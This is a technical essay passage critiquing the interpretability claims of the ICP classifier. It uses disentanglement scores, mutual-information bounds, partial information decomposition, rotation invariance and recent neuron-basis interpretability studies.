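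### A score for class separation

Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, one of the three criteria described in the first section, can be adapted to a classifier with little change. It is still a standard metric, and *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of how autoencoders organise meaning, lists it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calculates the score from a table of absolute importance weights, with factors as rows and dimensions as columns. The ICP heatmap has the same layout, with classes in place of factors.

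The calculation starts by dividing each absolute weight by the total of its column, so that every dimension has a set of shares that add up to 1:

p_cj = |W_cj| / Σ_k |W_kj|

If a dimension supports only one class, that class has a share of 1 and the entropy of the column is zero. If it supports all K classes equally, the entropy is log₂ K. Following the formula that *DCI-ES* (2022) sets out, the score of dimension j is

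S_j = 1 − H_j / log₂ K, where H_j = −Σ_c p_cj log₂ p_cj

It runs from 0 for a dimension that serves every class equally to 1 for a dimension that serves only one. The score of the whole matrix is the average over dimensions, with each dimension counted in proportion to its share of the total absolute weight. Here is the calculation for an invented matrix with four classes:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
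|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| ship | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Column entropy (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of total weight | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The matrix scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

Hu and colleagues' reading could be entirely correct even if the network had no class separation by this score. Suppose two of z's four dimensions have an absolute weight of 2 for every class and the other two have a weight of zero, while all four dimensions of y have an absolute weight of 1 for every class. The heatmap would have two dark columns on the left and four lighter ones on the right, so one part would use few dimensions and the other many. With the signs from the two-dimensional classifier above, the two active dimensions of z could identify all four classes by themselves. But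 the class-separation score would be 0 because every column is uniform.

Testing their own claim requires the entropy along each row, which measures how widely a class's weights are spread over dimensions. In this example, cat's weights in z are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 1 bit, equivalent to two equally used dimensions. Its weights in y are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the entropy is 2 bits, equivalent to four. The corresponding score in *DCI-ES* is completeness.

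The two scores are sensitive to different kinds of rescaling. Normalising by rows leaves the row entropies unchanged but alters the column entropies, so class separation should be calculated from the original weights. Changing a dimension's units alters the row entropies but not the column entropies. If the dimension's values double and its weights halve, each column's shares stay the same, but each row's shares shift towards other dimensions. One should therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension across images before calculating row entropies.

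Entropy is also a harsh measure of separation. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a dimension should score well if it reflects one factor strongly and all the others equally weakly, but that the many small shares raise its entropy and so lower its score. With ten classes, a dimension whose weight for cat is nine times its weight for any other class scores only 0.22. A matrix of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution scores about 0.11. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and it would be useful to compare ICP, the partial versions of ICP and random matrices of the same size over several training runs. Hu and colleagues released their code and models with their paper, which should make much of this easy to do.

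### Mutual information calculated from weights

This score also has an interpretation in terms of mutual information. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* treats an importance matrix, scaled to sum to 1, as a joint probability distribution over dimensions and factors. For the four-class matrix above, this means picking a cell at random with probability proportional to its weight. Knowing the cell's dimension then provides 1.2 of a possible 2 bits of information about its class, a ratio equal to the score of 0.6. The match is exact because all four classes have the same total weight.

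In *Supposed Maximum Mutual Information for Improving Generalization and Interpretation*, Kamimura (2019) bases a training method on a similar quantity. For each neuron, Kamimura divides the absolute values of its outgoing weights by their sum and treats the results as probabilities. The mutual information between two layers is high when each neuron connects strongly to only one neuron in the next layer and all the receiving neurons are used equally. The four-class matrix has a mutual information of 1.20 bits.

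This quantity differs from the mutual information in the ICP objective because its calculation uses no images or labels. A dimension with the same value on every image carries no information about the class, but it counts as perfectly specialised in Kamimura's calculation if it has one large weight.

Kamimura considers this mutual information almost impossible to maximise directly, and instead trains the network as if it were already at its maximum. After a round of ordinary training, the method keeps only the largest outgoing weight of each neuron and sets the others to almost zero. Training then resumes, and the cycle repeats. To interpret the finished network, Kamimura multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers, which gives a single "collective weight" from each input variable to each output. This leaves out the nonlinear functions between the layers, so the collective weights do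 not fully describe what the network computes.

Kamimura checked the collective weights against the coefficients of logistic regression, a model without hidden layers, on three small tables of data:

- For 200 crabs, where the task was to predict sex from six variables, the same variable came out on top in both models. A network trained without the method had almost the same collective weights.
- For 440 customers of a wholesaler, the task was to tell hotels and coffee shops from retailers. Again the two models agreed on the most important variable, and the method made it stand out more clearly than ordinary training did.
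- For 14,999 employees, the task was to predict who would leave the company. Here the account is inconsistent. Kamimura first identifies variable 5, time spent at the company, as having the largest weight towards leaving. When comparing the network with the regression, Kamimura names variable 6, whether the employee had had a work accident, as the largest in both.

If variable 5 is correct for the employee data, the two models disagree about the most important variable. Logistic regression is also a poor standard for that dataset, because it misclassified 22.7% of the test cases, compared with an average of 4.8% for the best network. The network must have learned something that the regression missed, and agreement with the regression's coefficients can't show whether the collective weights capture it. The comparison is more meaningful for the wholesale data, where the error rates were similar,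 at 9.8% and 9.1%.

Kamimura's method also produces separated weights by construction, since it deletes most of the alternatives. ICP never acts directly on the pattern of weights, so any separation in its heatmap would come from the information constraints and the data, and would be stronger evidence in that respect. But Hu and colleagues did not compare their heatmap with any other measure of what the dimensions do, even one as limited as a regression.

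## Whether the two parts carry different information about the class

ICP's independence penalty conflicts with the terms that train z and y to identify the class separately. A short calculation gives the minimum information that two good predictors must share, and it can be applied to a trained ICP network using published accuracy figures.

### The minimum overlap

The calculation starts from what z reveals about y and the label t taken together. One can count this with y first or with t first, and the total must be the same:

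I(z,y) + I(z,t|y) = I(z,t) + I(z,y|t)

The vertical bar means "given that one already knows". I(z,t|y) is the label information that z adds to y, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty that y leaves, which is H(t) − I(y,t). I(z,y|t) is what the parts share beyond the label, and it cannot be negative. Substituting these two limits gives

I(z,y) ≥ I(z,t) + I(y,t) − H(t)

If each part identified the CIFAR-10 class perfectly, the right-hand side would be 3.32 + 3.32 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, so the parts would have to share at least as much information as the whole label contains. If the parts were independent, the left-hand side would be zero, and the information they carry about the label could total at most 3.32 bits.

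### What the exact objective rewards

Suppose that training could compute every mutual information exactly. If the whole representation identifies the class, I(r,t) is the same in every case, and the comparison depends on

I(z,t) + I(y,t) − γI(z,y)

Two parts that both hold the full label and share nothing else score (2 − γ)H(t), while two independent parts score at most H(t). The redundant parts therefore score higher when γ is below 1, and the best independent parts score higher when γ is above 1. Partially overlapping parts never score higher than both, because each bit of label information beyond H(t), summed over the two parts, adds 1 to the score and the overlap it requires subtracts at least γ.

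The terms that concern the image make it even less likely that y and z carry different information about the label. αI(y,x) is highest when y contains all the information in the image, including the label if each image has only one correct label. Any label information in z then repeats what is already in y. Each bit of it raises the score by 1 through I(z,t), but lowers it by γ through I(z,y) and by at least β through I(z,x), because z cannot contain information about the label without containing information about the image. The full score is therefore highest with the whole label in z if β + γ is below 1, and with nothing in z if β + γ is above 1, so splitting the label between y and z is never the best outcome.

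The bottleneck objective alone has a similar all-or-nothing character when the label is a deterministic function of the input. Because a copy of the label is then optimal over a wide range of settings, as Kolchinsky and colleagues proved, changing β does not move the solution gradually from detailed to general. They demonstrated this on MNIST with a two-dimensional representation. Across all the values of β they tried, they found only three kinds of good solution:

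- With no compression, the representation held about 11.5 bits about the image.
- With moderate compression, it held the label and almost nothing else.
- With strong compression, it held nothing.

In theory the last change should happen at β = 1, but in their experiment it happened at about 0.45. They attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation, so the threshold for β + γ should not be treated as exact for a trained network either. They also proved that the result holds approximately when labels are nearly deterministic, as in a dataset with a few ambiguous images.

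Kolchinsky and colleagues squared the compression term to get intermediate solutions. The network then merged digits into groups with no evident meaning. One run put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third, and other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. Since the digits are about equally common, any grouping into sets of eight, one and one scores about the same. This matters for ICP because Hu and colleagues say that compression makes z carry "more general information". If that means a category such as "animal", the mutual-information terms do not favor it over an arbitrary set of classes of the same size.

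The third result of Kolchinsky and colleagues concerns networks that make no errors on their training images. Every layer of such a network must contain all the label information, so layers can differ only in how much other information they contain. Likewise, if ICP's classifiers on z and y both reached zero training error, both parts would contain all 3.32 bits of label information on the training images, whatever the value of γ.

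The meta-review of Hu and colleagues' NeurIPS submission does not mention the conflict between the label terms and the independence penalty. Its remark about redundancy concerned the surplus term I(r,t), not information that both parts contain. The meta-reviewer's only comment on the independence penalty was that minimising the mutual information between z and y was not a new technique.

### How much the trained parts share

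Panousis and colleagues provide the figures needed to apply the bound. They took an ICP network with the VGG16 design, trained on CIFAR-10, and held the layers that produce z and y fixed. They then trained new linear support vector machines on these outputs. Accuracy was 91.5% with z alone, 91.9% with y alone and 92.9% with both.

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. If a classifier with K possible classes is wrong on a fraction e of images, then

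H(t|z) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other classes is correct when that answer is wrong.

| Input to the classifier | Error rate | Remaining uncertainty, at most | Label information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 8.5% | 0.69 bits | 2.63 bits |
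| y alone | 8.1% | 0.66 bits | 2.66 bits |

The two parts therefore share at least 2.63 + 2.66 − 3.32 = 1.97 bits, or 59% of the label's entropy.

Panousis and colleagues did not make this calculation. It assumes that the ten classes are equally common and that accuracy on the test images equals the true rate. The second assumption is only approximately true, but with 10,000 test images the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the conclusion would hold even if the error were much larger. If z and y were independent, at least one of them would carry at most 1.66 bits about the label, and no classifier using that part alone could exceed 74% accuracy. A better classifier than the linear one could only raise the minimum overlap.

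Adding z to y raises accuracy by one percentage point, or a net 100 test images, so most of the class information in z is already available from y.

In their version of ICP, Panousis and colleagues raise the three accuracies to 91.9%, 92.4% and 93.4%, which they take as a hint that the representations are more diversified. Higher accuracy does show that the parts contain more label information that a linear classifier can use, but not that they contain different information. When each part predicts the class better on its own, the minimum overlap goes up, in this case to 2.03 bits. The accuracy gain from adding z to y is still one percentage point.

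The independence penalty may still have removed other kinds of overlap. The bound leaves out I(z,y|t), which is what the parts share beyond the label, such as a detail of the background. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) argue that this is the only overlap worth removing. Their method trains several networks, or several branches of one network, to predict the same class and averages their predictions. They call it "detrimental" to fully disentangle features that must predict the same label, and penalise I(z,y|t) instead of I(z,y). A discriminator compares pairs of features from one image with pairs from two images of the same class. If it can tell them apart, the features from the same image share something other than the class.

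Rame and Cord tested both penalties with four branches of a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-100:

| Penalty on overlap | Accuracy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 76.98% |
| all shared information | 77.30% |
| only what is shared beyond the label | 77.51% |

The method in the last row beat the one in the second by 0.21 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the last method over three runs was 0.17 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.07 points. Rame and Cord also compared how often the branches made the same mistakes. Penalising all shared information could make the mistakes equally diverse, but the individual branches were then less accurate, as one would expect if the penalty had removed label information.

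### Independence works against class separation

Even if ICP did make its parts independent, they would not specialise in different classes. A problem with four equally common classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) shows why. The label's entropy is 2 bits.

The label can be divided into a two-bit code. Let z distinguish animals from vehicles, and let y distinguish cats and ships from dogs and trucks. Knowing z does not help to predict y, so the parts are independent, and together they identify every class. But neither part alone is sufficient for any class. Recognising a cat requires both z, which indicates that the picture shows an animal, and y, which indicates that it shows a cat or a ship.

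The other way is to separate the classes. Let z indicate "cat", "dog" or "neither", and let y indicate "ship", "truck" or "neither". Each part now has its own classes, which is the specialisation a person might hope for, but the parts are no longer independent. If z indicates "cat", y must indicate "neither", and if z indicates "neither", y must indicate "ship" or "truck". Both parts show whether the picture contains an animal or a vehicle, so they share 1 bit.

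The table compares these arrangements with one in which both parts hold the full label. The score is again I(z,t) + I(y,t) − γI(z,y).

| Arrangement | I(z,t) | I(y,t) | I(z,y) | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full label in both parts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Separated classes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two-bit code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

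Separating the classes between the two parts never gives the single highest score. Repeating the label scores higher when the independence penalty is weak, and the two-bit code scores higher when it is strong. This also applies beyond four classes. Whenever one part indicates a class from its own set, it rules out every class in the other part's set, so the two parts cannot be independent.

This result is about the separation between z and y, not between the dimensions within each part. If both parts hold the full label, each part could consist of four single-class detectors, or of two dimensions that both matter for all four classes. Every term in the table would have the same value either way.

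### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information alone cannot fully describe how two parts divide the label. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed splitting I(r,t) into separate components, a method now called partial information decomposition. With two parts, there are three kinds of component:

- **Unique information** is available from one part only. If z is a copy of the label and y is constant, all the information is unique to z.
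- **Redundant information** is available from either part. If both are copies of the label, all of it is redundant.
- **Synergistic information** is available only from the two parts together. If z and y are random bits and the label is whether they differ, neither bit alone helps to predict the label, but together they determine it.

The mutual informations fix only the difference between two of these components. As Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) set out in *Quantifying unique information*,

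redundant − synergistic = I(z,t) + I(y,t) − I(r,t)

For the ICP network that Panousis and colleagues examined, the right-hand side is at least 1.97 bits, because I(r,t) cannot exceed H(t). Any decomposition that rules out negative synergy must therefore assign at least 1.97 bits to redundancy.

Calculating each component separately requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Williams and Beer calculate how much information each part provides about each class, take the smaller of the two amounts, and average over the classes. Bertschinger and colleagues start from decisions. In their approach, z has unique information only if there is some decision that a person could make better on average by seeing z than by seeing y. For the four-class examples, the two definitions give these results in bits:

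| Arrangement | Definition | Redundant | Unique to z | Unique to y | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full label in both parts | either | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separated classes | either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-bit code | smaller amount per class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit code | decisions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The definitions agree about separated classes but disagree about the two-bit code. Williams and Beer's definition counts the bit as redundant because z and y both provide 1 bit about every class. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition counts each part's bit as unique, because only z helps to decide whether the picture shows an animal and only y helps to decide whether it belongs with cat and ship.

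Critics of Williams and Beer's definition think its result for the two-bit code is wrong, because the definition treats equal amounts of information as the same information. Liardi, Down and colleagues report in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) that the dispute remains open. Researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches since 2010, and several of the properties they want from a definition are incompatible with one another. Some argue that the two parts in this example should not count as redundant, because they are independent. Others reply that the four classes are only labels, which could be renamed A, B, C and D, and that nothing in the probabilities marks "animal" and "cat or ship" as different subjects.

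Whether z and y carry "different information" about the class can therefore depend on the definition. The independence penalty cannot resolve this, since I(z,y) is zero for the two-bit code under both definitions.

### Why a few dimensions might be enough

The ICP heatmap has few important dimensions on the left and many on the right. Hu and colleagues attribute this contrast to general information in z and specific information in y. But in Panousis and colleagues' results, a linear classifier tells the ten classes apart almost as accurately from z as from y, which does not suggest that z is limited to general information about the class.

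The KL penalty on z might also explain why few dimensions survive, whether their information is general or specific. It pushes a dimension towards noise unless that dimension helps classification enough. *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (2022) points out that, for Gaussians like those in ICP, the penalty is a sum over dimensions, so it tends to grow as a representation uses more of them.

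*Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018) proves the simplest case of this mechanism for a related penalty. If a unit sends the same signal for every input, moving its contribution into the constant that the next layer already adds leaves the predictions unchanged and reduces the penalty. The unit's signal must therefore be zero at the optimum.

Variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct images and have a KL penalty of the same form, also provide experimental evidence. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) examines one with 50 units trained on MNIST. All the inactive units had collapsed to the standard Gaussian, where their penalty is zero, while the active ones were relatively far from it. Much of this pruning happens early in training, when the rest of the network is still poor and so reducing the penalty is an easy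 way to reduce the loss. Units that become inactive almost never recover. The number of active units can therefore depend on the order in which the network learns, as well as on how many units the task needs.

Fewer dimensions could also become sufficient without competition between the parts. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used partial information decomposition to estimate how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They studied MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers whose neurons could take only a few distinct values. This average fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. The full calculation is practical only for small layers, since the decomposition has 7,579 components for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. For larger layers, Ehrlich and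 colleagues sampled neurons or treated groups of them as single units.

None of these experiments tested ICP, but a few measurements on an ICP network could distinguish pruning from Hu and colleagues' explanation. The simplest is the average KL penalty of each dimension in z. If it is close to zero for most dimensions, training has switched those dimensions off. Comparing the network with a VIB network that has the same β and number of dimensions would then show whether y plays any part. If the VIB network keeps about as many active dimensions as z does, the KL penalty is enough to explain the pattern. Varying γ with β held fixed would test the independence penalty in the same way.

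To test whether z is more general, one could train classifiers on each part to predict broad categories, such as animal or vehicle, and details that vary within a class, such as the colour of the background. If Hu and colleagues' explanation is right, z will do nearly as well as y on the categories but much worse on the details. Pruning alone gives no reason to expect this difference. A further test would replace the KL penalty with an estimate of I(z,x) for the whole of z, like the one Kolchinsky and colleagues used on MNIST. That estimate does not penalise each dimension separately, so if the weights then spread over many dimensions, the form of the KL penalty, rather than compression itself, produced the few dark columns.

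## Why mutual information does not favour individual dimensions

In the four-class example in the previous section, every term of the ICP objective had the same value whether a part consisted of four single-class detectors or of two dimensions that both matter for every class. This holds far beyond that example because exact mutual information depends only on what one can learn from the representation as a whole, so it does not favour one way of spreading the content across dimensions over another.

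### Invertible transformations change no information

A transformation f is invertible if one can recover r exactly from f(r). Doubling every dimension and rotating the representation are both invertible, but setting a dimension to zero is not.

Suppose the representation takes the value a. Then f(r) takes the value f(a), and no other value of r leads there. The statements "r = a" and "f(r) = f(a)" therefore pick out exactly the same images, and the probability of each label is the same given either one. Averaging over all values gives H(t|f(r)) = H(t|r). Since H(t) does not involve the representation,

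I(f(r); t) = I(r; t)

Nothing in this argument depends on t being a label, so the result also holds for the image x. (For continuous variables the proof needs more care, but the conclusion is the same.)

Applying one invertible transformation to z and a different one to y leaves all six terms of ICP's exact objective unchanged. A transformation that mixes z with y can change I(z,x), I(y,x) and I(z,y), so the objective distinguishes the two parts from each other, but it does not favour any choice of dimensions within each part. This affects Hu and colleagues' own claim as well as the stronger one about classes. If two dimensions of z are enough for classification, a rotation can spread their content over all of z without changing the exact objective.

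### Rotating a heatmap

A rotation can also remove the pattern from a heatmap without affecting a single prediction. The logits are the product Wr. If R is a rotation matrix and Rᵀ is its reverse, then

Wr = (WRᵀ)(Rr)

so a network with the representation Rr and the weights WRᵀ computes the same logits as the original. Here is a case with two classes, two dimensions and a rotation of 45 degrees:

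| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of a cat | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Representation of a dog | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Weights for cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Weights for dog | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Logits for the cat image (cat, dog) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Logits for the dog image (cat, dog) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Class-separation score | 1 | 0 |

The original heatmap has two dark cells on the diagonal and two empty ones, which is perfect class separation. After the rotation, all four cells have the same absolute value. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, doesn't favour either set of weights because the sum is 2 in both.

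Rotating a representation can also make its dimensions impossible to name. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) imagine a representation of faces with one dimension each for face direction, skin brightness and hair length. They rotate it so that the first dimension becomes 0.75 times direction plus 0.25 times brightness plus 0.61 times hair length, and the other two become similar mixtures. The rotated version is just as good for reconstructing the face, but none of its dimensions has a meaning of its own.

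### What the bottleneck objective leaves out

Invertible transformations more complicated than rotations can preserve the information while making the representation much harder to use. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, made this one of their main objections to training classifiers on the exact bottleneck objective. They argue that a good representation should be informative about the label, compressed, simple to decide from, and robust to small changes in the input, but the objective covers only the first two.

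Their example has inputs in four separate regions, two for each of two classes. One network puts the classes on either side of 1/2, so a single threshold separates them. Another scrambles the regions, so separating the classes takes a more complex rule. Both outputs contain all the information about the label and equal amounts about the input, so the bottleneck objective rates them equally. An objective that measured the label information remaining after the threshold is applied would rate them very differently. If the regions are equally likely, thresholding preserves the full 1 bit of label information in one such simple output and none in its scrambled counterpart.

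In a network that is invertible by design, every layer contains the same information about the image, whatever the weights are. Amjad and Geiger point out that such networks nevertheless matched the best classifiers of the time. An ideal observer could learn as much about the class from the pixels as from the last layer, yet a linear classifier does much better on the last layer. Training could not have changed the amount of information, so it must have improved the form of the representation.

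Amjad and Geiger also show that the bottleneck objective is nearly impossible to train on for deterministic networks, which add no noise. If the inputs vary continuously and the network uses common activation functions such as tanh, I(x;r) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, because a real number can hold unlimited detail and the network preserves an infinite amount of it. For a finite training set of 50,000 distinct images, I(x;r) stays at 15.6 bits as long as every image has its own representation. Merging the representations of two images lowers it by 0.00004 bits, but weight changes that neither merge nor separate representations have no effect. The objective is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training.

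ICP adds noise to its representation, so neither of these problems applies to it directly. The objective's insensitivity to the form of the representation is harder to avoid. Amjad and Geiger conclude that designing penalties that directly target the desired properties may be more fruitful than repairing the bottleneck objective. For class separation, one could penalise the column entropies of the weight matrix, which training could reduce without estimating mutual information.

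Amjad and Geiger deliberately left statistical independence between dimensions off their list of properties, although many researchers want representations to have it. They note that features people understand can be dependent, such as an object's size and weight. If size and weight followed a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8, they would share 0.74 bits. In an ICP network with size in z and weight in y, the independence penalty would apply to all 0.74 bits. Replacing weight with "how much heavier the object is than others of its size" would bring the penalty to zero, but most people would find plain weight easier to understand.

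### How noise can single out the axes

The best reply to the invariance argument is that nobody trains on exact mutual information, a point Amjad and Geiger make themselves. They note that the upper bound in Alemi and colleagues' VIB does change under invertible transformations and favours tight clusters, and they credit at least part of the method's success to such departures from the original objective.

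Noise alone makes mutual information depend somewhat on the form of a representation. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) showed that wide networks with slightly noisy neurons best maximise information about the class, as ordinary training does, by expanding the representation near the boundaries between classes and contracting it elsewhere. They found this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. But the result concerns how easily one can distinguish neighbouring inputs, which stays the same if the representation and its noise rotate together, so it does not assign a role to individual neurons.

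Most of ICP's surrogates are also unaffected by rotation. A fully connected classifier can absorb a rotation into its weights, and so can a discriminator whose first layer is fully connected. The standard Gaussian in the KL penalty has the same shape in every direction. The exception is the noise in z, which the network draws independently for each dimension, with a separate σ. If the values of σ differ, a rotation makes the noise correlated across dimensions, and the network cannot produce correlated noise.

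Rolínek and colleagues worked out what this does in variational autoencoders. In their simplest example, a decoder turns a code with two dimensions, u and v, into three outputs: 4u + v, −3u + v and 5u − v. Noise in u adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the squared error, while noise in v adds only 3 times its variance. The KL penalty limits the total precision, which here fixes the product of the two standard deviations. The error is lowest when u is precise and v is noisy, at 24.5 times that product. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder adjusts, the multipliers 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5. Noise in either dimension now adds substantial error, and the lowest error is 52.4 times the product. Without noise, the two codes would be equally good.

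They proved, for a simplified form of the loss, that the optimum is always a code whose dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions. (In the example, a slight further rotation of the original code achieves this and brings the error down to 23.2.) To test the explanation, they trained a version of the β-VAE that could produce correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. The table gives its disentanglement scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

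| Network | 2D shapes | Synthetic data, linear | Synthetic data, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with independent noise | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The β-VAE with independent noise scored highest on all three datasets, although some scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.31. Allowing correlated noise left it about as disentangled as a plain autoencoder, or less so. The information terms alone did not produce the alignment, which therefore seems to come from the restriction to independent noise. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers adopted this restriction mainly for convenience.

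ICP's compressed part has preferred axes, but they are not necessarily the ones that separate classes. Subtracting 1 from both dimensions of the cat and dog detectors in the rotation table changes no predictions and gives cats a mean of (1, −1) and dogs a mean of (−1, 1). If the noise in each dimension has a variance of 0.25, the KL penalty is 1.18 bits per dimension, or 2.36 bits in total.

In the rotated version, cats have a mean of (1.41, 0) and dogs a mean of (−1.41, 0). The second dimension no longer distinguishes the classes and adds the same amount to both logits, so it can become pure noise, which reduces its penalty to zero. The first dimension has the same variance as before and a penalty of 1.90 bits. The gap between the two logits has the same distribution in both versions, so they predict equally well, but the rotated version has a lower total penalty. In this example, the penalty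 tends to prune dimensions in a way that favours a single dimension for both classes over a separate detector for each.

With ten classes, the preferred axes would depend on which distinctions need the most precision. One axis might separate animals from vehicles, for example, a distinction that would matter for every class. The enriched part has no KL penalty, so training can shrink its noise almost to nothing, and rotating y then has little effect on the objective.

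### Ruling out negative values

A simpler way to break the symmetry is to forbid negative values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar representations to different images. They proved that rotating the representations leaves any such objective unchanged if it depends only on the similarities or distances between pairs of representations. They break this symmetry by passing the representation through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

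In the cat and dog example, the 45-degree rotation gave the dog a value of −1.41, which this rule excludes. With one image at (2, 0) and another at (0, 2), the only rearrangement that keeps all values non-negative and all distances intact is to swap the two dimensions. This works only if the images lie on the axes. If the only representations were (2, 1) and (1, 2), one could rotate them by up to 26 degrees in either direction without producing a negative value. Wang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem therefore requires every underlying category to have at least one image that belongs to it alone. They also assume that the two copies of an image behave like independent draws from one category. The solution is then unique except for the order and scale of the dimensions, and each dimension represents one category.

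The theory predicts a readable heatmap when the underlying categories are subclasses, such as breeds of dog. In that case, there is an optimal linear classifier in which each class has non-zero weights only on its own subclasses. This property, called full class separation, follows from the assumptions about the data and the requirement that values be non-negative.

In trained networks, about 90% of the dimensions were zero for any given image, whereas ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The images that activated a dimension also belonged to the same class more often. Wang and colleagues then tested how the information was spread by training linear classifiers on a quarter of the dimensions, using ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

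| Dimensions used | Ordinary contrastive learning | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|
| all 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| the 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |

For the ordinary network, the choice of dimensions given to the classifier made little difference, as expected if no axis is special. For the non-negative network, the classifier performed as well with the most active quarter of the dimensions as with all of them, and clearly worse with a random quarter.

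They also measured disentanglement with a score based on mutual information. For each dimension, it estimates the information about the image that is in that dimension but not in the others. The score does change under rotation, because it has a separate term for each dimension. An objective could include such terms, but ICP's terms concern only whole parts. The top ten dimensions averaged 5.93 in the non-negative network and 0.79 in the ordinary one (both multiplied by 100). But the averages over all dimensions were 0.48 and 0.47, so the advantage is confined to the top ones.

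Wang and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary classifiers by making the representation and the classifier weights non-negative. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet-100 from 76.1% to 78.6%. With extra layers before the classifier, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues call this a preliminary study. They report accuracy and training speed for these classifiers but not disentanglement, so the evidence of better-separated dimensions comes from the networks trained without labels.

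### Whether single dimensions are the right units

This matters only if single dimensions are worth interpreting. For years many interpretability researchers thought they were not, because neurons often responded to several unrelated things. The usual remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of many neurons as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several studies from 2026 have reopened the question, though they concern networks trained without mutual-information terms like those ICP adds, and most examine language models.

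Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing", and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

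Anthropic's research supports a related but narrower claim, that a description of a dimension should take its effects into account. In a classifier, the dimension's weights determine those effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, a seemingly arbitrary pair, and contributes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is rarely the whole explanation.

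The disagreement now is partly about compactness. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, or piece of text, fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A set that large is far from compact, even if a person could label every neuron in it. inneratom-ai did not test the claim that most neurons have one main function.

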